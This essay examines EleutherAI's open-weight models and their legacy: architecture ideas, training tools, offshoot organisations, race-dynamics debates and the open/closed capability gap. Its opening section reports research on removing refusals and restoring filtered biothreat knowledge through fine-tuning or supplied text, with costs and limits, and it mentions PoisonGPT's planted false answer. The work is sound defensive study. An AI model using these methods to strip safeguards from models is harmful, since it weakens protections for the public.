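EleutherAI later worked on making open weights safer. Developers usually fine-tune a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested leaving dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data instead.

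"Deep Ignorance" describes several models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and some on text without material related to biological threats. The filters flagged documents using a list of about 6,000 terms. The stricter filter dropped every flagged document, or 8 to 9 percent of the total. For the last stage of training, the milder filter sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

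The researchers measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, so they kept only the questions that were harder to guess. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

Then the researchers tried to teach the missing biology to the filtered models. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, these models still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. In earlier studies, safeguards added after pretraining had mostly failed within a few hundred steps, and in this study even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid them. The filtered models did improve with fine-tuning, so Casper's statement in the University of Oxford's announcement that the filtered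 model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" is too strong. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary for general readers, claims resistance to tampering but not immunity.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount". The run took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text, and note that the test and its accompanying collection of papers cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. Filtering also fails when the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, as the filtered models then did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A second safeguard helped against supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood both that and fine-tuning. The models were weak for their size, and the test measures knowledge of facts, which is only part of what a person would need to cause harm.

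Later studies disagree about how well filtering works. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the same models and argue that much of the apparent resistance comes from the form in which the weights are stored, not from the missing knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge in models of up to a billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers. When Glarou and Jaggi also trained the filtered model during pretraining to do badly on medical text, it needed 2.1 million. Both figures are far below 305 million, but the models were smaller and the measure was different. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still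 ranks filtering among the most durable defences but advises against relying on it alone.

Deep Ignorance also reverses one of EleutherAI's assumptions from its 2021 post, that trying to keep models from bad actors was futile. The paper's summary expresses hope that filtering will be enough against "data-scarce actors", people without the means to gather the missing knowledge. The change makes sense if a poorly funded person could do great damage with a capable model, as might be true of biological weapons.

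But filtering would not have prevented any of the four cases. O'Brien and colleagues found that it works for precise knowledge but not reliably for behaviour such as toxicity, which a model can learn from many kinds of text. Hateful posts, fraudulent emails and friendly conversation require only fluent writing. In PoisonGPT, the false answer was added after EleutherAI had finished training the model.

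## What did later open models take from EleutherAI's work?

NovelAI and Databricks built models directly on GPT-J's weights, but most later open models did not use them. Meta, for example, trained LLaMA from scratch, starting with random weights, so LLaMA contains nothing that GPT-J learned. EleutherAI could influence such models only through its design choices, its training and testing software, the Pile, and people who learned to build large models there and then moved on.

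### Rotary position embeddings

A transformer needs to keep track of word order. In its attention step, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. It compares one token's query with another token's key by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results to get a score. The higher the score, the more information the first token draws from the second. This calculation doesn't account for the tokens' positions in the text, so GPT-3 adds a learned list of numbers for each position to the token's own numbers at the start.

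Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed rotating the queries and keys instead. Take a query with only two entries, *q* = (*q*₁, *q*₂), for the token at position *m*. The method turns it through an angle *mθ*, where *θ* is a fixed number:

*q′* = (*q*₁ cos *mθ* − *q*₂ sin *mθ*, *q*₁ sin *mθ* + *q*₂ cos *mθ*)

It turns the key *k* of a token at position *n* through *nθ* in the same way. Rotation doesn't change the length of either arrow, so the score becomes

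*q′* · *k′* = |*q*| |*k*| cos(*φ* + (*m* − *n*)*θ*)

where *φ* is the angle from *k* to *q* before the rotation. The positions now appear only as the difference *m* − *n*. If *θ* is 10 degrees, the method turns tokens at positions 7 and 4 by 70 and 40 degrees, which changes the angle between them by 30 degrees. Tokens at positions 107 and 104 also end up with a change of 30 degrees.

Real queries and keys have many entries, so the method splits them into pairs and turns each pair at its own rate. For pair *i* of a list with *d* entries, the rate is *θᵢ* = 10000^(−2(*i*−1)/*d*). The first pair turns one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and completes a circle in just over six tokens, while the last pairs barely turn over hundreds of tokens. If every pair turned at the same rate, the model would confuse distances that differ by a full circle.

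Su and his co-authors worked at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen. Su had already presented the method in Chinese blog posts, one of which is available in English as *Transformer Upgrade Path*. EleutherAI's post *Rotary Embeddings* credits him with the method and reports that it had attracted interest among Chinese researchers. The post's stated aim was to bring the method to a wider academic audience. EleutherAI published it on 20 April 2021, about six weeks before GPT-J, which uses the method.

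The post also compares three ways of encoding position, using models of about 1.4 billion parameters that EleutherAI trained on the Pile. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, was 9.39 with GPT-3's method, 9.23 with the method from Google's T5 and 8.78 with rotary embeddings. The rotary model also learned about 30 percent faster than the one with GPT-3's method. The extra arithmetic for rotary embeddings slowed training by only 1 to 3 percent.

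Some English-speaking readers learned of rotary embeddings through EleutherAI. The Gradient's newsletter *Gradient Update #1* referred readers to the group's post for the mathematics. The range of model sizes the newsletter gives, from 125 million to over a billion parameters, matches EleutherAI's tests. Phang and colleagues cite a 2021 tweet by Stella Biderman that jokes about how much EleutherAI "hypes rotary embeddings".

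LLaMA provides stronger evidence. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists its changes to the original transformer and names the model that inspired each one. For rotary embeddings it names "GPTNeo" and cites Su and colleagues for the method. "GPTNeo" almost certainly means GPT-NeoX-20B, because the paper elsewhere uses "GPT-Neo" for the 2022 model by Black and colleagues, and the original GPT-Neo, released in March 2021, uses learned positions like GPT-3's. Google's PaLM, a closed model with 540 billion parameters announced in April 2022, also uses rotary embeddings, but its paper cites only Su and colleagues for them.

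Hugging Face's software for running LLaMA also reuses some of EleutherAI's code, according to a notice at the top of the file. For rotary position embeddings, it uses GPT-NeoX's layout, which pairs each entry in the first half of a vector with one in the second half. GPT-J's code pairs neighbouring entries instead. The two layouts are mathematically equivalent once the weights are reordered to match.

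Rotary embeddings have outlasted every EleutherAI model. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call them a core component of modern transformers for language, images and 3D data. They would probably have spread without EleutherAI. Su's group had released its code, and by July 2021 *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) had applied the method to speech. EleutherAI may still have led Meta to adopt them sooner, since Meta's OPT models were using learned positions as late as May 2022.

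### Parallel layers

The second design idea came from GPT-J's own developers, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, *A*, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, *F*, which processes each token separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, a standard layer turns its input *x* into its output in two stages, while GPT-J does both at once:

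Standard: *y* = *x* + *A*(*x*), then output = *y* + *F*(*y*)

Parallel: output = *x* + *A*(*x*) + *F*(*x*)

The parallel layer is faster. Developers split each layer of a large model over several chips, which have to add up their partial results and share the total after each step. According to *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), the parallel layer needs one such exchange instead of two and lets the chips merge some small multiplications into larger ones that run more efficiently. Black and colleagues report that it sped up training by 15 percent in GPT-J's code.

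The drawback is that the feed-forward step can't use attention's output from the same layer. *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023) suggests that this does little harm because attention adds only a small amount to *x*, so the feed-forward step receives nearly the same input either way. Falcon, a series of open models from Abu Dhabi, uses the design. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) credits Wang and Komatsuzaki with introducing it and reports no measurable loss of quality.

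Google had used this design in PaLM a year earlier, also crediting Wang and Komatsuzaki. This is the clearest documented case of a leading closed lab taking something from EleutherAI. Google did not need GPT-J's weights, because anyone could read the design in the code. It probably did benefit from EleutherAI having trained a full model that way and shown that it performed about as well as Curie. A 15 percent gain is useful on a very expensive training run, but it would not make a model far more capable.

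Touvron and colleagues did not adopt parallel layers for LLaMA. *PaPaformer* (2025) describes LLaMA's architecture as widely adopted among later open models, so the typical open model now has rotary embeddings and standard layers.

### The GPT-NeoX library

Training a model with 20 billion parameters means dividing the work among many GPUs and keeping them synchronized. EleutherAI began writing software for this, called GPT-NeoX, in January 2021, when CoreWeave offered its hardware. The group started from two open libraries, Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Much of the work was tedious. EleutherAI recalls needing two weeks to get the network between CoreWeave's machines working properly, and then crashing its training run more than once by filling the disk.

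After GPT-NeoX-20B, the group used the library for Pythia, its series for studying how models change during training. *Pythia* models have rotary embeddings and parallel layers, and *Pythia* (2023) counts 154 saved snapshots per model, against eight for BLOOM. (The same paper reveals that AI21 Labs trained its closed Jurassic-1 on the Pile, which the researchers first discovered by getting the model to reproduce parts of it.)

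Other developers also used GPT-NeoX. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, trained its first StableLM language models with it and released them in April 2023. The start-up Together followed in May with RedPajama-INCITE, a family of models with three and seven billion parameters. These models used Pythia's architecture, but Together copied the mix of training text that Meta had described for LLaMA, a better model than any EleutherAI had released.

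None of this required downloading GPT-NeoX-20B. The GPT-NeoX library also had substitutes. BigScience, for example, trained BLOOM with its own combination of Megatron and DeepSpeed, and Stability and Together could probably have done the same with some engineering time.

### The evaluation harness

EleutherAI's evaluation harness is a program that runs the same tests on different language models. Many small decisions in testing can change the result. In a multiple-choice test, the software typically computes the probability the model assigns to each answer and picks the most likely one. This puts longer answers at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the total by another probability below one. One correction is to divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters in the answer. Touvron and colleagues took this method from EleutherAI's harness for most of LLaMA's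 multiple-choice tests and used OpenAI's method for two others.

How a model is graded can matter as much as its size. On the Hendrycks test, EleutherAI found that grading a model on the text of the right answer instead of its letter raised scores about as much as going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. A bug in EleutherAI's code for merging GPT-NeoX-20B's files lowered its scores and led the group to announce that the model did worse than Meta's 13-billion-parameter Fairseq model on standard tests. The bug probably helps explain why EleutherAI's February 2022 judgement was so much more negative than its April count.

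In 2023 Hugging Face chose EleutherAI's evaluation harness to run its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Users soon noticed that LLaMA scored well below Meta's published results on the Hendrycks test. Hugging Face traced the gap to differences in how programs posed and graded the questions. EleutherAI now calls the harness "the standard tool for measuring open models". The leaderboard makes that claim believable, at least for the years when developers competed for a place on it.

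The leaderboard probably helped open models improve, because anyone choosing a model to fine-tune could see which ones scored best. It probably also encouraged developers to train for the tests. The harness works on anyone's model, so its influence didn't depend on EleutherAI publishing weights, although the group might never have written it without its own models to compare with GPT-3.

### People and organisations

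EleutherAI's website states that community members "seeded or contributed to" BLOOM, Stable Diffusion and other projects. Those two verbs make very different claims.

CarperAI is the most direct offshoot of EleutherAI's work. Phang and colleagues describe it as a lab within EleutherAI for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI had used the technique to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Louis Castricato set up CarperAI in spring 2022 because he saw nobody building an open equivalent. Within eight months it had 13 full-time staff, more than 40 volunteers and two software libraries, including trlX, which lets other groups apply the technique to open models.

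Leahy and Black left EleutherAI to run Conjecture, which grew to 18 full-time staff in its first year. It did little for later open models because it worked on alignment, mostly in private.

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, was active on EleutherAI's Discord server and recruited much of his first team there. EleutherAI confirms that Stability hired most of its members with experience in generating images from text. But the link between the two is easy to overstate. In February 2023 Mostaque said that EleutherAI had basically split in two, with the capabilities researchers at Stability and the alignment researchers at Conjecture. His account leaves out the people who stayed at EleutherAI and turned it into a non-profit institute in early 2023. Stability helped to support them. His account also leaves out OpenAI, which hired Ben Wang, the co-developer of GPT-J, and Leo Gao, the lead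 author on the Pile.

Stable Diffusion owes little to the GPT-3 replications. EleutherAI's image work grew out of models whose weights OpenAI had published. In July 2021 OpenAI released image generators that could draw only a fixed set of categories. Six days later Katherine Crowson, who was part of EleutherAI's community, had combined them with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, so that people could ask for any picture they liked. Stable Diffusion itself came mainly from a university group in Munich and the start-up Runway, with Stability paying for the computers. EleutherAI's members contributed to it, but "seeded" goes too far. (Critics also accuse Leahy of feeding a race between AI companies by helping Stability to get started.)

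EleutherAI also contributed to BLOOM, BigScience's model, but it did not start the project, and BLOOM has neither rotary embeddings nor parallel layers. According to EleutherAI's history, Biderman and a colleague became heavily involved in BigScience in mid-2022, only weeks before BLOOM came out. That date is probably too late, because Biderman and Gao had already co-written BigScience's T0 paper, from October 2021. EleutherAI also met Hailey Schoelkopf through BigScience, and she went on to do much of the work on Pythia, EleutherAI's later set of models.

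### LLaMA's larger effect

Apart from rotary embeddings and the scoring method, Touvron and colleagues took little from EleutherAI. They used a book collection from the Pile, but all books together made up 4.5 percent of their training mix, and 82 percent came from two filtered versions of a public web archive. They took other design details from GPT-3 and PaLM. The most important lesson came from DeepMind, which had shown that for a given amount of computation, a smaller model trained on more text performs better than a larger one trained on less.

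Touvron and colleagues trained small models for longer than DeepMind's formula recommends, because small models take less compute to run. The seven-billion-parameter LLaMA was trained on a trillion tokens, two and a half times as many as GPT-J. It scored 76.1 percent on HellaSwag and 70.1 percent on Winogrande, compared with 66.1 and 65.3 for GPT-J. Test procedures may have differed a little, but hardly enough to explain the ten-point gap on HellaSwag. The 13-billion-parameter version beat the full GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single GPU.

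Training the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, took 2,048 GPUs about 21 days. That is nearly six times as many GPU-hours as EleutherAI used for GPT-NeoX-20B, on the same type of chip. A training run that large would have been hard to do on donated hardware.

Meta had meant LLaMA only for approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. The public then had roughly what EleutherAI had promised in 2020, an English model as good as the full GPT-3. By the end of March 2023, Stanford had fine-tuned LLaMA into Alpaca, another group of academics had produced Vicuna, and a programmer had released software that ran the smaller versions of LLaMA on a laptop. GPT-J had not led to such a sudden burst of work, partly because it was a weaker model and partly because it came out almost 18 months before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field wanted a chatbot of their own.

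Llama 2 followed in July 2023. Its licence removed the main advantage that EleutherAI's models still had, and the survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) describes the model as useful for both research and business. By 2025 developers looking for a model to adapt usually started from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or one of a few other families from well-funded companies. None of these families was built from EleutherAI's weights, although nearly all use rotary embeddings.

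GPT-J is now mainly a subject of research. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) examines it alongside Llama 3.1, released three years after GPT-J. EleutherAI reports over 100 million downloads of its models, a thousand times the figure from its first anniversary, but that total includes Pythia, and neither count can be converted into a number of users.

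### If EleutherAI had kept the weights private

If EleutherAI had trained the same three models and published the code, designs and test scores but not the weights, Google could still have adopted parallel layers, and Meta could still have read about rotary embeddings in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. StableLM and RedPajama-INCITE could still have used the library, and Hugging Face could still have used the harness. But developers could not have fine-tuned the models to make others such as Sigurd and Dolly, and outsiders could not have checked the test scores for themselves.

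There would probably have been an indirect loss too. EleutherAI had left the GPT-Neo weights in storage for months because, it recalls, its members didn't expect much interest in such small models. The release brought press coverage and established the group as a serious one. Without it, fewer volunteers might have joined and sponsors might have given less. It isn't possible to say how many later projects depended on that reputation.

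If the volunteers had never tried to replicate GPT-3, CarperAI and Conjecture probably would not have taken the form they did, because their founders met and learned the work at EleutherAI. Stability would have had to find staff elsewhere. Other groups could have filled the remaining gaps more easily. Stanford published its own test suite for language models in late 2022, Nvidia's and Microsoft's training libraries were already public, and parallel layers are simple enough that somebody else might have tried them. Google's developers would probably have found Su's paper without help, since they cite it directly.

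Without EleutherAI's work, LLaMA would most likely have appeared at about the same time. Meta had the computers, DeepMind's results and its own experience with OPT. At worst, LLaMA might have used a slightly poorer way of encoding word order.

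## Did the releases shorten the lead of the closed labs?

In 2023 two anonymous critics published an assessment of Conjecture, the alignment company that Leahy runs. They accused him of having used his earlier work at EleutherAI to accelerate AI capabilities and add to race dynamics, the pressure on developers to move faster and less carefully because a rival might overtake them. They thought EleutherAI had mostly failed at its safety aims. They also reported that several people in AI safety, including Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned EleutherAI that an open-source collective would be hard to control.

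Their main evidence was Stability AI. They called EleutherAI "pivotal" to its creation because Mostaque had recruited much of his first team from the Discord server. They expected another well-funded company aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to make the race worse. They criticized the models much less. They found Leahy's case for publishing them plausible and objected mainly to the lack of a staged release. So their criticism is mostly of what grew out of EleutherAI's community, and only slightly of the release of GPT-J's weights.

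EleutherAI could have affected the closed labs' lead in several ways. Its code and designs could have helped leading developers directly, and its success could have drawn attention and money to large language models, produced new competitors, or made publishing weights look normal. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others, and it helps to know first how long the lead was.

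### How long the lead was

In a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier examined how quickly GPT-3's abilities spread. He did case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, using published facts, conversations with developers and his own estimates. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. The first equally good model whose weights outsiders could get was Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after the paper. Cottier counts GPT-NeoX as an unsuccessful attempt to replicate GPT-3.

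OpenAI's seven-month lead over DeepMind ended in December 2020, when DeepMind had Gopher but was a year away from announcing it. Cottier thinks that DeepMind could have published about nine months sooner than it did, and that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months. Counted from when OpenAI could have published, its lead was therefore closer to eleven months. By either count, the lead ended three months before EleutherAI published its first model, GPT-Neo.

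| OpenAI's lead with GPT-3 over | Model that ended it | Months after the GPT-3 paper | What EleutherAI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| other closed labs | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 | nothing, since GPT-Neo came later |
| outsiders who wanted weights as good as the largest GPT-3 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 | little, perhaps a week or more through the Pile |
| outsiders who wanted weights as good as Curie, the second-largest | GPT-J | 12 | about six months |

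EleutherAI clearly shortened the lead in the last row. The six-month figure comes from the earlier comparison with Meta's Fairseq models. But a lab that fears being overtaken mostly watches its closest rivals, and in 2021 those were other well-funded companies. A volunteer group that had matched OpenAI's second-largest model a year late could take some customers from OpenAI's cheaper products, but it could not have looked likely to build the next GPT-3.

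### Direct technical help

Cottier is 90 percent confident that training code released a year or more after the original result speeds up the next models of the leading companies (Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic) by no more than a month. He was writing about the code behind GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM, and he reasons that these companies already had private software that did the same job. He makes an exception for code with a large efficiency gain that even a leading lab had not found, but he saw no strong evidence of this in his cases. Google's use of GPT-J's parallel layers in its PaLM model comes closest, and it saved perhaps 15 percent of the training time.

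Most of the open software that others relied on also came from outside EleutherAI. Nvidia's Megatron code, which EleutherAI and BigScience both built on, was also used for OPT-175B and AI21's largest Jurassic-1 model. Sid Black told Cottier that the code was frustrating to extend but very fast, and that he was glad to have it.

Cottier reached a similar view about weights. Anyone who has them can test prompts and fine-tune cheaply, so published weights speed up progress on particular uses. Training a stronger model takes computing power and engineers who have done it before. He found that these were the two main obstacles for groups trying to match GPT-3, and published weights provide neither. He guessed that wide access to OPT-175B and BLOOM would speed up progress on particular tasks by half a month, with a 90 percent range of zero to two months. He expected no significant effect on the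 general abilities that come from larger training runs.

Those figures are for OPT and BLOOM, and he gave none for the weights of GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B. GPT-J may well have had a larger effect on everyday uses. He put his figure low partly because users already had APIs and would soon have other open models, but when GPT-J came out in June 2021, OpenAI's API still had a waiting list and the next comparable open model was six months away. GPT-J probably had a smaller effect on the frontier, since it was much further behind the frontier than OPT-175B was.

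All these numbers are one researcher's judgements. Cottier says he is highly uncertain about the effect of individual publication decisions, and nobody can check a claim about how much later Google would have trained a model. The estimates also cover only technical help, not whether a release made a rival nervous.

Cottier is less precise about data. Meta trained OPT-175B partly on a subset of the Pile, which may have saved it more than a week, though he notes that borrowed data sometimes causes more trouble than it saves. Microsoft and Nvidia also used parts of the Pile to train Megatron-Turing NLG, which was three times the size of GPT-3, so companies near the front used the data too. Still, good free data probably helps companies that are catching up more than it helps a leader that has already built its own dataset.

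In 2022, an EleutherAI member briefly answered the charge in a comment below an essay on AI acceleration by Hobbhahn and Räuker. The member repeated the GPT-NeoX-20B paper's argument that the models were too far behind the frontier to speed it up much and that alignment research needed large models. The essay describes four attitudes to acceleration, from rejecting all of it to welcoming all of it, and EleutherAI's answer fits the one that accepts a little acceleration as a side effect of safety work.

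Hobbhahn and Räuker replied that if a researcher who cares about safety can benefit from access, so can one who doesn't. Their search of 2021 papers found 533 with safety keywords and 35,000 to 47,000 on AI and machine learning in general, so a tool that was equally useful to everyone would reach at least 65 other researchers for each one in safety. But GPT-J was not equally useful to everyone, since the people advancing the frontier worked at companies with better models. Most of the others who gained from it were not in a position to advance the frontier.

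Even a one-month effect would matter if it were real, because the release would have to make up for a month of lost alignment research. By Hobbhahn and Räuker's count, the whole field was producing about 45 papers a month. This is only a rough measure of the loss, because keyword searches miss some papers and a few good ones can outweigh the rest.

### Attention and money

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and open training software. Most of the excitement came after the GPT-3 paper, when people with API access began posting demonstrations on Twitter. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told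 him that colleagues there had started scaling up before the paper, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

This supports EleutherAI's claim that OpenAI had already done most of the damage, though not a figure as exact as 99 percent. It is also hard to see what GPT-Neo could have taught a lab that had finished Gopher. Leahy makes the same point more strongly, saying that critics who blame EleutherAI for drawing attention to scaling have hindsight bias, because everyone at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind understood scaling and only the alignment community did not.

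His two arguments seem to conflict. If the leading labs already understood scaling, the GPT-3 paper can't have done much harm by revealing it to them. He may mean that they understood it very soon after the paper, which would remove the conflict. Irving's account suggests something in between, that labs were already moving toward scaling and sped up once OpenAI had shown results.

EleutherAI may have made more of an impression on investors and companies without models of their own, and its reputation did attract investment. CoreWeave, which was starting a cloud business, donated the computing power for GPT-NeoX-20B to test its hardware and learn what training a large model requires. It then helped sell access to the model. Nat Friedman, then the head of GitHub, approached the group in late 2021, donated money and encouraged Leahy to think about founding a company. Leahy's company, Conjecture,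 which was set up to work on alignment, raised about 10 million dollars in 2022, some of it from Friedman.

The critics also conjectured that EleutherAI's wish to please sponsors, who cared mostly about what the models could do, may have held back its safety research. That is a reasonable suspicion about any group that depends on donated computers, but they gave no example of a sponsor steering the work. They also didn't name a leading lab that raised its spending because of EleutherAI.

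### New competitors

Stability AI is the critics' strongest example. A newcomer like it could add to the number of companies racing towards AGI. It could also make a future moratorium on AI development harder to enforce, because Stability published most of what it made. According to the critics, it had raised 100 million dollars, ten times as much as Conjecture.

They also conceded that, as far as they knew, Stability had not made much technical progress of its own. That weakens the argument considerably, because a newcomer has to come near the closed labs, or at least look as if it might, to shorten their lead. Stability's first language models came out in April 2023, a month after GPT-4, and were far weaker. Its image generator did put pressure on closed competitors, but the GPT-3 replications contributed little to that.

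"Pivotal" is also stronger than the evidence supports. Mostaque had money and an interest in open models before he had a team, so without the Discord server he would probably have recruited more slowly or hired different people. The two organisations were still closely linked. Stability provided much of EleutherAI's computing power and formally employed some of its main staff for a time, and Mostaque joined Leahy on the board of the non-profit institute that EleutherAI became. It is fair to hold EleutherAI's leaders partly responsible for a company they worked with so closely. But Stability's support mostly arrived after the three releases, so it would be odd to count it as an effect of publishing GPT-J in particular.

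Conjecture's managers replied in a letter, which the critics printed with their article. The managers called the article a hit piece and declined to go through it point by point, so they never addressed the claim about Stability. But they objected that the critics had called the release of small models rash while also finding the arguments for it plausible, and the critics changed the wording. The managers added that these releases came before Chinchilla, the 2022 DeepMind result on smaller models that later guided LLaMA. Until then, developers tended to judge a model's power by its size, and a model with 6 or 20 billion parameters looked safely small next to GPT-3. That reasoning would not have justified a release after LLaMA.

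The letter says that critics were blaming the wrong people for the race. It claims that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, because they wanted to, not because investors or the market forced them. If so, a few more competitors would hardly change how fast they moved. But the letter also cites an Anthropic pitch to investors, which said that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. That gives companies a reason to hurry that depends entirely on their rivals.

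The critics replied that they still worried about Conjecture even though they also worried about other labs. They had already written that they considered OpenAI extremely harmful and thought Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic. Both sides seem to agree about which companies matter most, but they disagree about whether the people who helped a smaller company get started deserve much criticism.

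### A norm of openness

The critics were confident that developers should not publish the weights of sufficiently capable models, and they expected enthusiastic talk about open source to make it harder to withhold them. They worried that each harmless release would make the next one look normal, until somebody published a dangerous model out of habit. A similar argument had persuaded Leahy not to publish his GPT-2 copy in 2019.

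Leahy's account partly supports the critics. EleutherAI decided case by case what to release, but he says that several open-source groups split off from it or are distant relatives, and that some of them want everything to be open. He strongly disagrees with them and thinks what they are making is a bad idea. Evidently, some groups followed EleutherAI's example without adopting its conditions. It is unclear how many of them would have held the same views anyway, since free software had a long tradition of unconditional openness before language models.

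The leading labs became more secretive. Cottier predicted in 2022, with 70 percent confidence, that the top three developers would publish less because their models were becoming more valuable and more dangerous. He saw the open projects of EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience as a reaction to that secrecy and expected the reaction to last at least five more years. After that, he thought it would more likely than not weaken considerably, because the leaders might be so far ahead that nobody could replicate their work, or the groups that could keep up might decide that publishing had become too risky.

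So any effect on norms was on the developers trailing the leading labs, and the largest of these, Meta, had published model weights before EleutherAI existed. EleutherAI may have mattered more to BigScience and the small groups Leahy has in mind, where its people went and its reputation counted.

### An attempt to add it all up

In a 2022 interview, Leahy conceded that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake", but added that it was not insane to disagree with him about it. In favour of the release, he cited other people's research with the models and the practical knowledge he had gained himself, which helped him set up Conjecture.

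The interviewer later tried to score EleutherAI's overall impact on a scale where −1 means as much harm as publishing the GPT-3 paper did. He gave each effect a range that he thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the true value.

| Effect | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Making researchers more interested in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Harm from later models built with the same infrastructure | −1 | −0.1 |
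| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Core members moving into alignment careers | 0.25 | 1 |
| Making alignment researchers more interested in present-day models | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Creating a place where both groups talk to each other | 0.35 | 0.8 |

He added up the low ends and the high ends of his scores and got a range from −1 to 3.275, which he summarised as plausibly net good. On these numbers, almost all the good came from the community. The midpoints of the last four rows, none of which is about a published model, add up to 2.1. The midpoint for GPT-J is −0.1, and the midpoints of the first four rows add up to about −0.96. Someone who accepted all his scores could think that EleutherAI was good for the world but that its publications were slightly bad for it.

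The effects of the releases and the community are hard to separate, though, because EleutherAI's reputation came partly from the releases and probably helped draw people into the community.

The interviewer rightly admitted that one can't really add ranges this way. Suppose each true value has a 10 percent chance of falling below the low end of its range. If the estimates are independent, the chance that two both do so is 1 percent, and the chance that all eight do is one in a hundred million. The chance that the true total is below −1 is therefore far less than 10 percent. Similarly, a single die shows a 1 once in 6 throws on average, but two dice total 2 only once in 36.

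If the estimates are independent and their errors are roughly bell-shaped, the usual method is to add the midpoints and combine the half-widths by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. The midpoints add up to about 1.14. The half-widths run from 0.04 for scaling to 0.45 for later models, and combine to

√(0.15² + 0.04² + 0.45² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.375² + 0.2² + 0.225²) ≈ 0.84

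That gives an 80 percent range of about 0.3 to 2.0, entirely above zero. Adding the ends would be correct only if all eight estimates were always wrong in the same direction and to the same degree. The correct range is probably somewhere between the results of the two methods, because a person who overrates the value of interest in alignment will overrate it in several rows at once. So the faulty sum made EleutherAI look more doubtful than the interviewer's own scores imply.

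The individual scores are a bigger problem than how they were added up. A researcher who joined the server, became interested in alignment and then changed career could count in three rows. No row covers Stability AI, which became the centre of the case against EleutherAI the following year. The interviewer had also just spent hours talking to Leahy and one of GPT-J's developers, which he said gave him a clearer sense of their perspective. Those conversations may have made him more sympathetic as well as better informed.

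The unit of the score is also unclear. Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months. If that were the GPT-3 paper's only harm, a score of −0.4 for GPT-J would mean it sped them up by 2.4 months, which is very hard to believe because both companies already had much stronger models. The interviewer may also have been counting misuse or other harms, but he didn't say so.

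### The gap today

Open models have since come much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. It measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

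The four-month lag depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date when the best model available was not significantly better. An open model could meet this standard by beating the older model in only 5 percent of the statistical re-runs. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also thinks it may have underestimated the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed labs do not always release their strongest models.

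*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattack skill, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The strongest open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

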